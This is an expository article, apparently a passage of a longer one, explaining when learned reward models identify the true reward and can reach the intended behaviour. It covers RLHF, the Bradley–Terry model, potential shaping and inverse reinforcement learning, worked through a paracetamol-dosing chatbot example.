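# Identifiability and reachability of reward functions in learned reward models

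## Reward functions, policies and preference rankings

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a numerical measure of good behaviour from human data instead of using one written by a programmer. The result is a reward model, a function with adjustable parameters that assigns a number to a piece of behaviour. Developers use this number to train another AI system or to pick the best of several outputs.

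How far anyone can trust a reward model depends on two properties, identifiability and reachability. The reward function behind people's choices is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it, at least up to differences that don't matter. The behaviour the designers intend is reachable if some setting of the model's parameters produces it. A reward model can have one property without the other. Both are properties of maps between sets, so this section defines the sets first.

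### Decision processes and policies

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′) that gives a number to each step, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there.

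A chatbot for parents can serve as an example. The starting state is the question "How much paracetamol can I give my child?", and the chatbot has three possible replies: ask for the child's weight, quote the range on the label, or decline to answer. Quoting the label ends the conversation with a reward of 1, and declining ends it with a reward of 0. Asking earns 0 but leads to a second state, in which the parent has supplied the weight and the chatbot's only move is to give the exact dose, for a reward of 2.5.

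A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.8, asking first has a return of 0 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, compared with 1 for the label and 0 for declining. With γ = 0.3, the return from asking drops to 0.75, so the label has the highest return. If only half of parents came back with a weight, the expected return from asking at γ = 0.8 would be 1, the same as for the label. So a reward function determines behaviour only in combination with γ and the transition rule.

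A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return, J(π), is the average of G over the trajectories it produces. A chatbot that picks among the three replies at random has J = 1. One that asks nine times in ten and otherwise declines has J = 1.8, and one that always asks has J = 2. J ranks all policies, with ties allowed, and an optimal policy is any policy with the highest J.

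A full ranking of policies gives more information about the reward function than the optimal policy alone. Suppose always asking has a return of 2, always quoting the label 1.5, and always declining 0. Always quoting the label then ranks above tossing a coin between asking and declining, which has an expected return of 1. If the return for quoting were 0.5 instead, it would rank below the coin toss, though always asking is optimal in both cases.

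Work on language models simplifies this setting, as Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The prompt is the state, the complete response is the action, there is no next state, and the response gets one score with no discounting. The paracetamol example becomes a single prompt x with three responses, and using their returns as scores gives r(ask) = 2, r(label) = 1 and r(decline) = 0.

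### Learning a reward from demonstrations or comparisons

Nobody observes a reward function directly, so any learning method has to assume some relation between the reward and the data people produce. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* treats this point as central to the field. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists demonstrations, numerical ratings, critiques, free-text feedback and comparisons as forms of this data. Demonstrations and comparisons are the main ones.

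Learning a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Given the policy of a pharmacist who always asks for the child's weight, for example, it looks for a reward function under which that policy makes sense.

Far too many reward functions can explain the same choices. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 explain the pharmacist's choices, but so do 50, 1 and 0, or 2, 0 and 1. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They identified the size of this set as the key difficulty, which they called "degeneracy", and proposed a heuristic that chooses the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from its rivals. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021),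 in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, say that Russell (1998) had already noticed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and trace the underlying question to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on control theory. They also point out that a constant reward fits any demonstration, because it makes every action optimal. Some of the extra reward functions are harmless, since certain changes to a reward function (potential shaping is the best known) never alter which policies are optimal. A constant reward is not harmless, because an agent trained on it has no reason to do anything in particular.

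Demonstrations also require somebody who can perform the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train simulated robots that no human could easily control, so they asked people to compare behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, usually in three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious reward function.

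To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt it reads

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

For trajectory clips, the sum of the rewards along each clip replaces r. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In the paracetamol example, the gap between asking and quoting the label is 1, and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so 73% of comparisons should favour asking. The gap between asking and declining is 2, so 88% of those comparisons should favour asking.

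The formula also works in reverse. If 73% of people prefer asking, the gap between the scores must be log(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. If the model is right, enough comparisons therefore determine every gap between scores, but not the overall level, since scores of 12, 11 and 10 predict the same choices as 2, 1 and 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, makes the general point that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. Christiano and colleagues set the level by normalising the learned rewards to a mean of zero.

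The assumption that the Bradley–Terry model is right matters, because the model implies that people almost never pick the worse option once the gap is large, while real people make mistakes at any gap. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. People also disagree with one another. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) agreed among themselves only about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts for sentiment or as summaries, compared with 25% for guessing. A reward model that gives each response a single score treats all of that disagreement as noise.

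### Training a policy on the learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these pieces together in two stages, starting from a language model that can already follow instructions.

In the first stage, developers fit the reward model, usually by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with a small layer that returns one number. Liu and colleagues write the simplest version as r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of numbers the network uses to represent prompt x and response y (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model) and η is a list of adjustable weights. For each human comparison, training lowers the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. In practice, developers adjust the whole network along with η.

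In the second stage they adjust the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The expectation is over prompts x from a dataset and responses y that π produces. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from the starting policy π₀, which is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the responses of π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as π moves away from π₀. The positive weight β determines how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

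According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps some variety in the responses and holds the policy near the texts used to train the reward model, where the model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, where human raters judged only the style, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as the starting point for a method that skips the separate reward model:

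π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the untrained chatbot asks for the weight 20% of the time, quotes the label 50% of the time and declines 30% of the time. With β = 1, the best policy asks 47% of the time, quotes the label 43% of the time and declines 10% of the time. With β = 0.5 it asks 73% of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9%.

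The penalty changes which policy is best. Always asking has the highest expected return, but at β = 1 it scores 2 − log 5 ≈ 0.39 on the regularised objective, below both the untrained chatbot (0.9) and the mixed policy above (1.14). A small β causes a different problem by magnifying slight errors in the scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that a small gap between two responses' scores can shift a lot of probability. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds between them by about 20.

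In early 2023 RLHF attracted much of the interest in post-training, which is all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text from the web. Lambert explains that RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers still use learned reward models for what no program can check, including style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. They also use them without reinforcement learning, to score a batch of candidate responses and keep the best. Here only the ranking of the responses matters, not the size of the gaps between their scores.

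### The chain of maps

A reward model's parameters determine a reward function, which then determines a policy (through training) or a ranking (through scoring). A reward function also determines data, namely the demonstrations or comparisons that a person with that reward function would produce. Skalse and colleagues treat policies, rankings and data alike as outputs of functions that take a reward function as input. Reward learning works backwards from the data to a reward function that would account for what people did.

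Problems can arise when a map is not injective or not surjective. A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. It is surjective if every possible output comes from at least one input.

Now imagine a toy reward model for the paracetamol prompt. In place of billions of parameters it has a dial with four settings.

| Setting | Scores (ask, label, decline) | People who prefer asking to the label | Trained policy at β = 1 (ask, label, decline) | Ranking |
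|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 73% | 47%, 43%, 10% | ask, label, decline |
| B | 12, 11, 10 | 73% | 47%, 43%, 10% | ask, label, decline |
| C | 4, 2, 0 | 88% | 73%, 25%, 2% | ask, label, decline |
| D | 1, 2, 0 | 27% | 12%, 81%, 7% | label, ask, decline |

The map from settings to scores is injective, because the four settings give four different rows of scores. The map from settings to comparison data is not injective, because A and B produce the same data, and no number of comparisons can distinguish them. This does no harm, since A and B also train the same policy. Demonstrations distinguish fewer settings. A pharmacist who always gives the top-scoring reply behaves identically under A, B and C, yet a chatbot trained on C asks for the weight far more often than one trained on A. Whether a collision does harm therefore depends on how the reward function is used. The changes to a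 reward function that don't affect a given use make up that use's ambiguity tolerance.

The other failure is that the map from settings to rankings is not surjective. Three responses have six possible rankings without ties, but the dial can produce only two of them. If the company decides that its chatbot should never discuss children's doses, it needs "decline" to rank first. No setting ranks it first, so collecting more data will not help.

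A gap like this can arise either because the dial lacks the necessary reward function or because no such function exists. The rankings are missing for the first reason, since scores of 0, 1 and 2 would put "decline" first but the dial has no setting that gives them. A policy that always asks is unreachable for the second reason. In the exact solution above, every response that π₀ sometimes gives keeps a positive probability, however far apart the scores are, so no reward function with finite values produces that policy, and enlarging the dial would not help.

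Fixing one failure need not fix the other. Adding settings for the four missing rankings would make the map to rankings surjective, but A, B and C would still produce the same ranking. Removing B and C would make the map injective, but it would still reach only two rankings. When the sets of settings and rankings are finite and the same size, each property implies the other, so six settings that all produce different rankings must cover all six rankings. This need not hold for infinite sets. For example, doubling maps different whole numbers to different whole numbers but never produces an odd number. The parameters of a real reward model and the policies it might induce both vary continuously, so proving one property doesn't establish the other.

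## When a learned reward distinguishes and reaches the intended behaviour

A few symbols let us define both properties exactly. Let θ be a setting of the reward model's parameters and R_θ the reward function it produces. Let R* be the true reward function, on which people base their choices. The data source f maps a reward function to the unlimited data that people with that reward function would produce. The use g maps a reward function to what the developers want from it, such as a trained policy or a ranking of responses.

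The reward function is identifiable for the use g if, for any two candidate reward functions R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

So if the data can't separate two candidates, the choice between them must make no difference to the use.

The intended behaviour is reachable if it equals g(R_θ) for some θ. If several behaviours would be acceptable, only one of them needs to be reachable.

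The identifiability condition comes from Skalse and colleagues and is weaker than the one in classical statistics. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, in the classical sense, a parameter is identifiable if the map from parameters to distributions of observable data is injective. Neural reward models generally don't meet the classical condition, often for reasons that don't matter.

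### Why the parameters themselves are not identifiable

Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. If the units use the ReLU activation, max(0, z), doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged, so infinitely many settings of the weights are equivalent. *Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, a documentation page for the reward-learning software econirl, therefore treats the raw weights as implementation details. The data can at best identify the reward function that the weights produce.

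Some different reward functions are interchangeable too. Adding a constant to every score is harmless when each response gets a single score, as the chatbot's dial showed. Multiplying every score by a positive number leaves rankings unchanged, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists rescaling among the operations that leave an optimal agent's behaviour unchanged. But rescaling alters a policy trained with a fixed penalty weight β, as doubling the paracetamol scores did.

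Even adding a constant to the reward can change which reply is best when conversations differ in length. In the two-step version of the chatbot, with γ = 0.8, subtracting 2 from the reward of every step lowers the return for asking to −2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = −1.6 and the return for quoting the label to −1, so quoting the label becomes the best reply. The return for asking falls further because that conversation has an extra step, where the constant is subtracted again.

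Developers can remove duplicate reward functions by convention, as Christiano and colleagues did by setting the mean reward to zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation rule for demonstrations, picking one reward function from each set of functions that produce the same policy. Such conventions make the map from the remaining reward functions to the data injective, but they add no information about what people want. If the discarded reward functions would have led to different behaviour in another environment, the convention only hides the ambiguity.

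### Ambiguity and ambiguity tolerance

Skalse and colleagues derive their condition from a simple model of learning. The learner observes f(R*) and, with unlimited data, settles on some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). The developers then compute g(R′), which is correct if it equals g(R*). Since nobody knows R* in advance, g must give the same output for any two reward functions that the data cannot distinguish.

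Any function of the reward groups together the reward functions that give the same output. Skalse and colleagues call this grouping the function's invariance partition. For a data source, the partition describes the source's ambiguity, since the learner could end up with any reward function in the same group as R*. For a use of the learned reward, it describes the ambiguity tolerance, since any reward function in R*'s group would serve equally well.

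On the chatbot's dial, comparisons group only (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) together. Training at β = 1 produces the same groups, so comparisons are enough for training. The pharmacist's demonstrations also put (4, 2, 0) in that group. This grouping is too coarse for training, but it matches the grouping for the ranking, so demonstrations are enough to rank the replies.

The conclusion about rankings holds only for the candidate scores this dial can produce. Scores of 2 for asking, 0 for quoting the label and 1 for declining would also make the pharmacist ask every time, but they rank declining above quoting the label. If the candidates include those scores, demonstrations no longer determine the ranking. Identifiability therefore always depends on the set of candidates.

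Skalse and colleagues write f ≤ g, and say that f is "no more ambiguous than" g, when every group of f lies inside a group of g. If f and g are both data sources, f then gives at least as much information about the reward as g does. If f is a data source and g is a use, g tolerates the ambiguity of f.

The order is partial because each of two sources can separate reward functions that cannot be told apart using the other. Suppose one group of parents compares asking with quoting the label, and another compares quoting the label with declining. Neither set of answers determines the other, but under the Bradley–Terry model they jointly determine every gap between the scores. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources always leaves strictly less ambiguity than either has alone. They add that most of the sources they studied have similar kinds of ambiguity within one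 environment, and suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity further.

Anything computed from an object is also at least as ambiguous as the object. If a procedure h computes g from f, then f ≤ g, because two reward functions with the same f(R) give h the same input and therefore the same output. Suppose a contractor who collects comparisons keeps only the majority votes, not the percentages. Scores of (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) then produce identical records, with asking preferred to the label and the label preferred to declining. The votes therefore don't determine how often the chatbot should ask at β = 1, and no training method can recover this from them.

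Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that a single candidate with a different optimal policy makes the condition fail, even if choosing the wrong candidate would lose almost no reward. In their three-action example, the data leave two candidates for the true reward, (1, 0, 0) and (1 − Δ, 1, 0), where Δ is small. The candidates have different best actions, but taking the first action loses nothing if (1, 0, 0) is true and only Δ if the other is. Lazzati and Metelli would therefore accept the data if some single choice loses no more than a chosen threshold under every candidate.

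To get this guarantee, the learner has to consider all the candidate rewards when it chooses. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods instead optimise an arbitrary reward function that fits. With Δ = 0.1, a learner that picked (0.9, 1, 0) would take the second action, which loses 1 if the true reward is (1, 0, 0). Lazzati and Metelli recommend minimising the worst-case loss. They suggest an even mixture of the first two actions here, but that would lose 0.5 if (1, 0, 0) is true. Taking the second action about 9% of the time and the first otherwise minimises the worst-case loss, at about 0.09.

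We can also measure ambiguity by how far apart two reward functions in the same group can be, under a chosen distance. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the largest such distance the upper diameter. It bounds the worst error a learner could make with unlimited data, but it can mislead when used to compare sources, because a source with small groups may still fail to distinguish two reward functions that a source with large groups distinguishes.

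### How much a reward model should be able to reach

Reachability depends on the image of the map from parameters to behaviour, the set of all outputs g(R_θ), so the true reward function need not be in the model's class. For example, a class that contains (4, 2, 0) but not (2, 1, 0) can still rank the paracetamol replies correctly.

Research on inverse reinforcement learning often assumes a form of reachability under another name. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it realizability, the assumption that the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal for some reward function in the class. If the assumption fails, their method still returns a reward function under which the demonstrator comes closest to optimal. Skalse and Abate's stricter definition of a robust learner requires that the learner's model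 could have produced any data the learner might receive, because what a learner does with data that is "impossible" under its model depends on details of the algorithm.

A surjective map would guarantee reachability because it produces every behaviour, but this is more than developers need. A class that can produce every ranking includes a setting that ranks a dangerous dose first, which the company behind the paracetamol chatbot has no use for. Developers who knew exactly which behaviour they wanted could write it down and skip reward learning. Since they don't, they need a class that covers every behaviour that might plausibly be the intended one, which is far fewer than all behaviours.

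Restricting the class of reward functions doesn't necessarily exclude harmful behaviour. Many reward models end in a linear layer, with r = η·φ, and replacing η with −η reverses every ranking. Unless something constrains η, such a model that can produce the intended ranking can also produce its opposite, so only the data can select the intended one. Safety therefore depends more on whether a harmful parameter setting fits the data than on whether one exists.

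### An example with three responses

Imagine one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. There are six ways to rank them without ties.

If A, B and C have feature values 0, 1 and 2, a one-feature reward model with weight θ gives them scores of 0, θ and 2θ. The ranking from highest to lowest is C, B, A if θ is positive and A, B, C if θ is negative. The model cannot reach the other four rankings because B always falls in the middle.

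A two-feature model gives A, B and C the scores 0, θ₁ + θ₂ and 2θ₁. The score of C fixes θ₁, and the score of B then fixes θ₂, so the model can give B and C any scores relative to A and can therefore reach all six rankings.

Now suppose people's true ranking is B, A, C, and the developers collect their answers one at a time.

| Answers so far | Rankings left in the one-feature model | Rankings left in the two-feature model |
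|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C and C, B, A | All six |
| B over A | C, B, A | B, A, C and B, C, A and C, B, A |
| B over A, B over C | None | B, A, C and B, C, A |
| B over A, B over C, A over C | None | B, A, C |

After one answer, the one-feature model fits the data perfectly and leaves only one ranking, so a developer using it would be certain of that ranking even though it puts the worst response first. The two-feature model would still leave three possible rankings, including the true one.

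The same data can identify a reward function well enough for one use but not for another. In the two-feature model, the answer "B over C" determines the best response but not the full ranking. That is enough for a chatbot that always gives the top response, but not for a system that scores a batch of candidates and keeps the best, because a batch might contain A and C, whose order is still unknown, but not B.

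In the one-feature model, no value of θ fits both "B over A" and "B over C". Developers could still fit the model with the Bradley–Terry loss. With equal numbers of the two answers, the best θ is 0 and all three responses tie. With three answers of "B over A" for every "B over C", the best θ is log 3 ≈ 1.1, and C ranks first again. People's preferences are the same in both cases, so the result depends on how often they were asked each question.

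This example also shows why checking identifiability and reachability only within the model's class is not enough. Suppose C is dangerous and the developers would accept any ranking that puts it last. The one-feature model can produce such a ranking (A, B, C), so an acceptable behaviour is reachable. Within the model's class, the answer "B over A" also determines the ranking, so the reward looks identifiable, but training on that answer puts C first.

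The problem is that the candidates do not include the true reward function. Adding it makes identifiability fail, because the true ranking B, A, C and the learned ranking C, B, A order A and B the same way. A guarantee requires that the identifiability condition hold with R* among the candidates, and that some θ reproduce the data R* would generate. Any θ with f(R_θ) = f(R*) then also has g(R_θ) = g(R*), which is the intended behaviour.

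### The trade-off between a narrow and a rich class

Narrowing the class of candidate reward functions can make the true one easier to identify, but it risks excluding the intended behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that removing candidates never increases the ambiguity of a data source and sometimes reduces it. For example, some reward functions differ only in how they divide a reward among the possible next states, while giving the same reward on average. Requiring the reward to depend only on the current state and action rules out such differences. They warn that these restrictions help only if the true reward function satisfies them and the learner always returns a reward function that does too.

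Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that restricting the class of reward functions can remove the ambiguity entirely. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and no such sum except zero is a combination of potential shaping and the costs in the environment's safety constraints. Then, under their assumptions about the demonstrator, unlimited demonstrations determine the reward exactly. They also show that if the reward is unrestricted and there is more than one state, demonstrations leave too much ambiguity for the learned reward to carry over to every slightly different environment and every level of the constraints.

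Developers who know how the environment works can check this condition on the features with a short calculation, but they cannot tell from the features alone whether the true reward function is a weighted sum of them. The one-feature model has the same weakness. No nonzero multiple of (0, 1, 2) is constant, so unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons generated by a reward in the class would determine θ exactly. But no value of θ produces the ranking B, A, C, so the model cannot represent the true reward if that is the true ranking.

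Which rankings a class excludes matters more than how many it excludes. Suppose the developers know that A is dangerous and require θ₁ and θ₂ in the two-feature model to be positive. A then always comes last, leaving only the rankings B > C > A and C > B > A. The one-feature model also allows two rankings, but here the restriction reflects something the developers know. Learning that B is preferred to A now gives them no new information, and comparing B with C determines the full ranking. If they were wrong about A, the restriction would exclude the correct ranking.

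A less drastic option keeps the rich class but makes the learner prefer some of its members. Adding a small penalty on θ₂² to the two-feature model's loss makes it act like the one-feature model until evidence contradicts the one-feature model's ranking. Trained on "B over A" alone, it ranks C first, then B, then A. When "B over C" is added, it ranks B first, with A and C tied. The penalty can still lead to a wrong answer when data are scarce, but more comparisons can correct it.

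Skalse and Abate describe a probabilistic version of this idea. Suppose the true reward function belongs to some "likely" set, such as simple or sparse reward functions, with probability at least 1 − δ, and the learner returns a member of that set whenever one fits the data. Then a guarantee proved for the set holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee's reliability depends on an accurate estimate of δ, which has to come from knowledge of people's preferences rather than from the choice of model.

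### Finite data, optimisation and input-to-output surjectivity

Identifiability is about what unlimited data would reveal, so it says nothing about how much data a learner needs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat that question separately. For a bounded reward built from d features, none larger than M in size, they show that

N = (32M²/ε²) · log(2d/δ)

demonstrations, rounded up, are enough for the learned policy to come within ε of the demonstrator's on the true objective, with probability at least 1 − δ. They measure this gap as a discounted average per step. With ten features, M = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 19,173 demonstrations, and at γ = 0.9 each should last 42 steps. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of demonstrations. The bound concerns behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place, so it can hold even when many reward functions fit.

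Conversely, more data of the same kind cannot fix a failure of identifiability. A million more comparisons of A with B would not show where C ranks, while one comparison of B with C would rule out a possible ranking. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this more generally for one standard model of demonstrators, in which even perfect knowledge of their behaviour does not determine potential shaping or the rewards for anything that never happens.

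Optimisation can also fail when both properties hold. Training may not find a good setting of the reward model even if one exists, and it may likewise miss a good policy for the learned reward. Skalse and colleagues note that practical reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy. They suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies instead of only the optimal ones, so that if training produces the second-best policy under the learned reward, that policy is also second-best under the intended reward.

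A policy can also do well in training without having learned to pursue the reward in general. The online guide *Reward Function Design* describes how this happens in systems that plan using a learned estimate of future reward. Training brings the estimate close to the true reward in familiar situations, but the estimate can differ from the true reward in unfamiliar ones, and the system still plans according to the estimate. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it can occur even when the right reward function has been identified.

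Reachability means that some choice of parameters produces the intended behaviour, whereas input-to-output surjectivity means that a trained network, with its parameters fixed, can produce every output from some input. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that the layers of most modern language models are surjective, except for a set of parameter values so small that training would almost never land on it.

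The main proof is short. Each of these layers shrinks or stretches its input x to a bounded size, applies some continuous function F to the result, and adds x back on, so the output is x + F(normalised x). Since F receives only bounded inputs, its own output is bounded too. To produce a target y, an attacker needs an x that satisfies

x = y − F(normalised x).

The right-hand side maps a large enough ball around the origin into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball to itself has at least one fixed point, and here that point is the required input. Attention and ReLU layers are not surjective on their own, but they become surjective inside this structure.

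As a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab found an input that made GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produce a 38-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article. They conclude that safety training can't, in principle, remove harmful outputs from such architectures. But their theorem for language models assumes the attacker can choose the vectors that represent words, whereas a real prompt must use vectors from a fixed vocabulary. The theorem also doesn't cover text generated one token at a time, and it shows that a suitable input exists but not that anyone could find it.

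Neither kind of surjectivity implies the other. The two-feature model can produce all six rankings of A, B and C as its parameters vary, but with fixed parameters it gives at most three different scores. A function that returns its input unchanged can output any number, but it has no parameters, so it can rank its inputs in only one way.

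## What demonstrations reveal about a reward function

A learner that can watch a demonstrator for as long as necessary can work out the demonstrator's policy in every state that keeps recurring by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action there, as Cao and colleagues point out. If the learner also knows exactly how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions, the remaining question is which reward functions would produce that policy.

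### Changes to a reward function that demonstrations can miss

The best-known of these changes is potential shaping. A potential function Φ assigns a number to each state, with zero for any state that ends the episode. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, two states A and B might have Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, with γ = 0.9.

| Step | Added reward |
|---|---|
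| A to B | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |
| B to B | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| A to A | 0 |

A round trip from A gains 9 and then loses 10, discounted to 9, so the loop adds nothing. An agent that starts in B and stays there loses 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10, and an agent that leaves B at once and stays in A also loses 10. In general, each step's γΦ(s′) cancels the next step's discounted −Φ(s), leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Since the starting states are the same for every policy, the ranking of policies doesn't change.

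In the two-step chatbot (γ = 0.8), the exact dose earned 2.5 and asking for the weight earned 0. Assigning a potential of 2.5 to the state where the parent has supplied the weight changes the reward for the dose to 0 and the reward for asking to 2. The return from asking is still 2, so we can't tell from a pharmacist's behaviour whether the reward comes from the question or from the dose that follows it. Cao and colleagues see separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

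Skalse and colleagues introduce a second change, redistribution over successor states, which alters the reward for particular next states but preserves the average reward of each action in each state. If half of parents asked for a weight come back with one, a reward function that gives +1 for asking when the parent returns and −1 otherwise is equivalent to one that gives 0 either way. If 80% came back, the first function's average would rise to 0.6 while the second's stayed at 0. This is one way a learned reward can fail in a new environment. Redistribution also allows any reward for steps that cannot occur.

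The loosest change is the optimality-preserving transformation, which keeps the optimal actions and lets almost everything else vary. A reward function R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if some function Ψ on the states satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. Here Ψ(s) is the best return available from s under the new reward. To build an example, choose any Ψ, set the reward of each optimal action so that the two sides match, and give the other actions anything lower.

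For the chatbot, let Ψ be 5 in the starting state and 10 once the parent has supplied the weight. Then the exact dose must earn 10 and asking must earn 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −3. The other two replies can earn anything below 5, for example −100 for quoting the label and 4.9 for declining. A perfect pharmacist would still always ask, even though these rewards make declining nearly as good as asking and quoting the label far worse.

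### Perfect and imperfect demonstrators

Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy determines the reward function only up to optimality-preserving transformations. The policy shows only which actions are optimal in each state. Any reward function with the same optimal actions satisfies the condition above, with Ψ set to its optimal value function.

The proof assumes that the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Without this assumption, a learner couldn't rule out a reward of zero everywhere. The assumption is demanding, but if it is false, the harm is limited when the goal is an optimal policy, because the learner will treat some optimal actions as inferior but won't treat an inferior action as optimal. The proof also assumes that the demonstrator's choice among optimal actions carries no further information about the reward. Otherwise, a demonstrator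 could in principle encode the whole reward function in the decimal digits of a single probability.

Researchers commonly use two models of an imperfect demonstrator. In both, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and λ sets how random the choices are. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator calculates Q as if all later actions will be optimal. A maximum-entropy demonstrator maximises return plus λ times the entropy (a measure of randomness) of its choices, so its Q accounts for the randomness of its later actions.

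Either kind of policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. To see why, work backwards from the probabilities:

1. The logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities, multiplied by λ, gives the difference between their Q values.
2. Adding the same number to every Q value in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the policy fixes Q except for one number per state. Changing those numbers is the same as potential shaping.
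3. The average reward of an action is its Q value minus the discounted value of what follows. The split of that average among the possible next states never enters the calculation, which leaves redistribution.

With λ = 1, an imperfect pharmacist would ask for the weight 67% of the time, quote the label 24% of the time and decline 9% of the time. The logarithms of 67/24 and 24/9 are both about 1, so the returns of the three replies are spaced about 1 apart. This rules out the reward function that gave −100 for quoting the label, which the perfect pharmacist's behaviour could not rule out.

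Cao and colleagues reach the same answer for maximum-entropy demonstrators by counting. With n states and k actions in each, the average rewards consist of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. They also give the full set of solutions:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where f is the average reward of an action. Every choice of v gives exactly one reward function that explains the policy π, and v is then that reward function's value function. Setting v to zero gives a demonstrator for whom the future makes no difference. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator.

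Economists studying people's choices over time faced the same problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 econometrics work as well as to Cao and colleagues. Most of these proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions, so they don't apply to, for example, a robot arm whose joints can take any angle. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

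The same paper shows that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But its error measure doesn't count errors in directions about which the demonstrations carry no information, so this rate applies only to the part of the reward that demonstrations can identify.

### Where the demonstrator never goes

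A learner usually sees trajectories, which show the policy only in the states the demonstrator visits. The two imperfect demonstrators take every action with some probability, so they eventually visit every state they can reach. According to Skalse and colleagues, when a learner sees these demonstrators' trajectories instead of their full policies, the only added ambiguity is that the reward for unreachable steps can be anything.

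An optimal demonstrator may avoid large parts of the environment, and the reward there can vary greatly as long as entering those parts doesn't become attractive. Suppose that declining to answer led to a state where the parent asks again. A perfect pharmacist never declines, so the demonstrations contain nothing about that state. A reward function could make it worth 100 and still fit the demonstrations, provided that declining earned less than 2 − 0.8 × 100 = −78. An agent that started in that state would then pursue a reward for which the demonstrations give no evidence.

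### Why mistakes carry information

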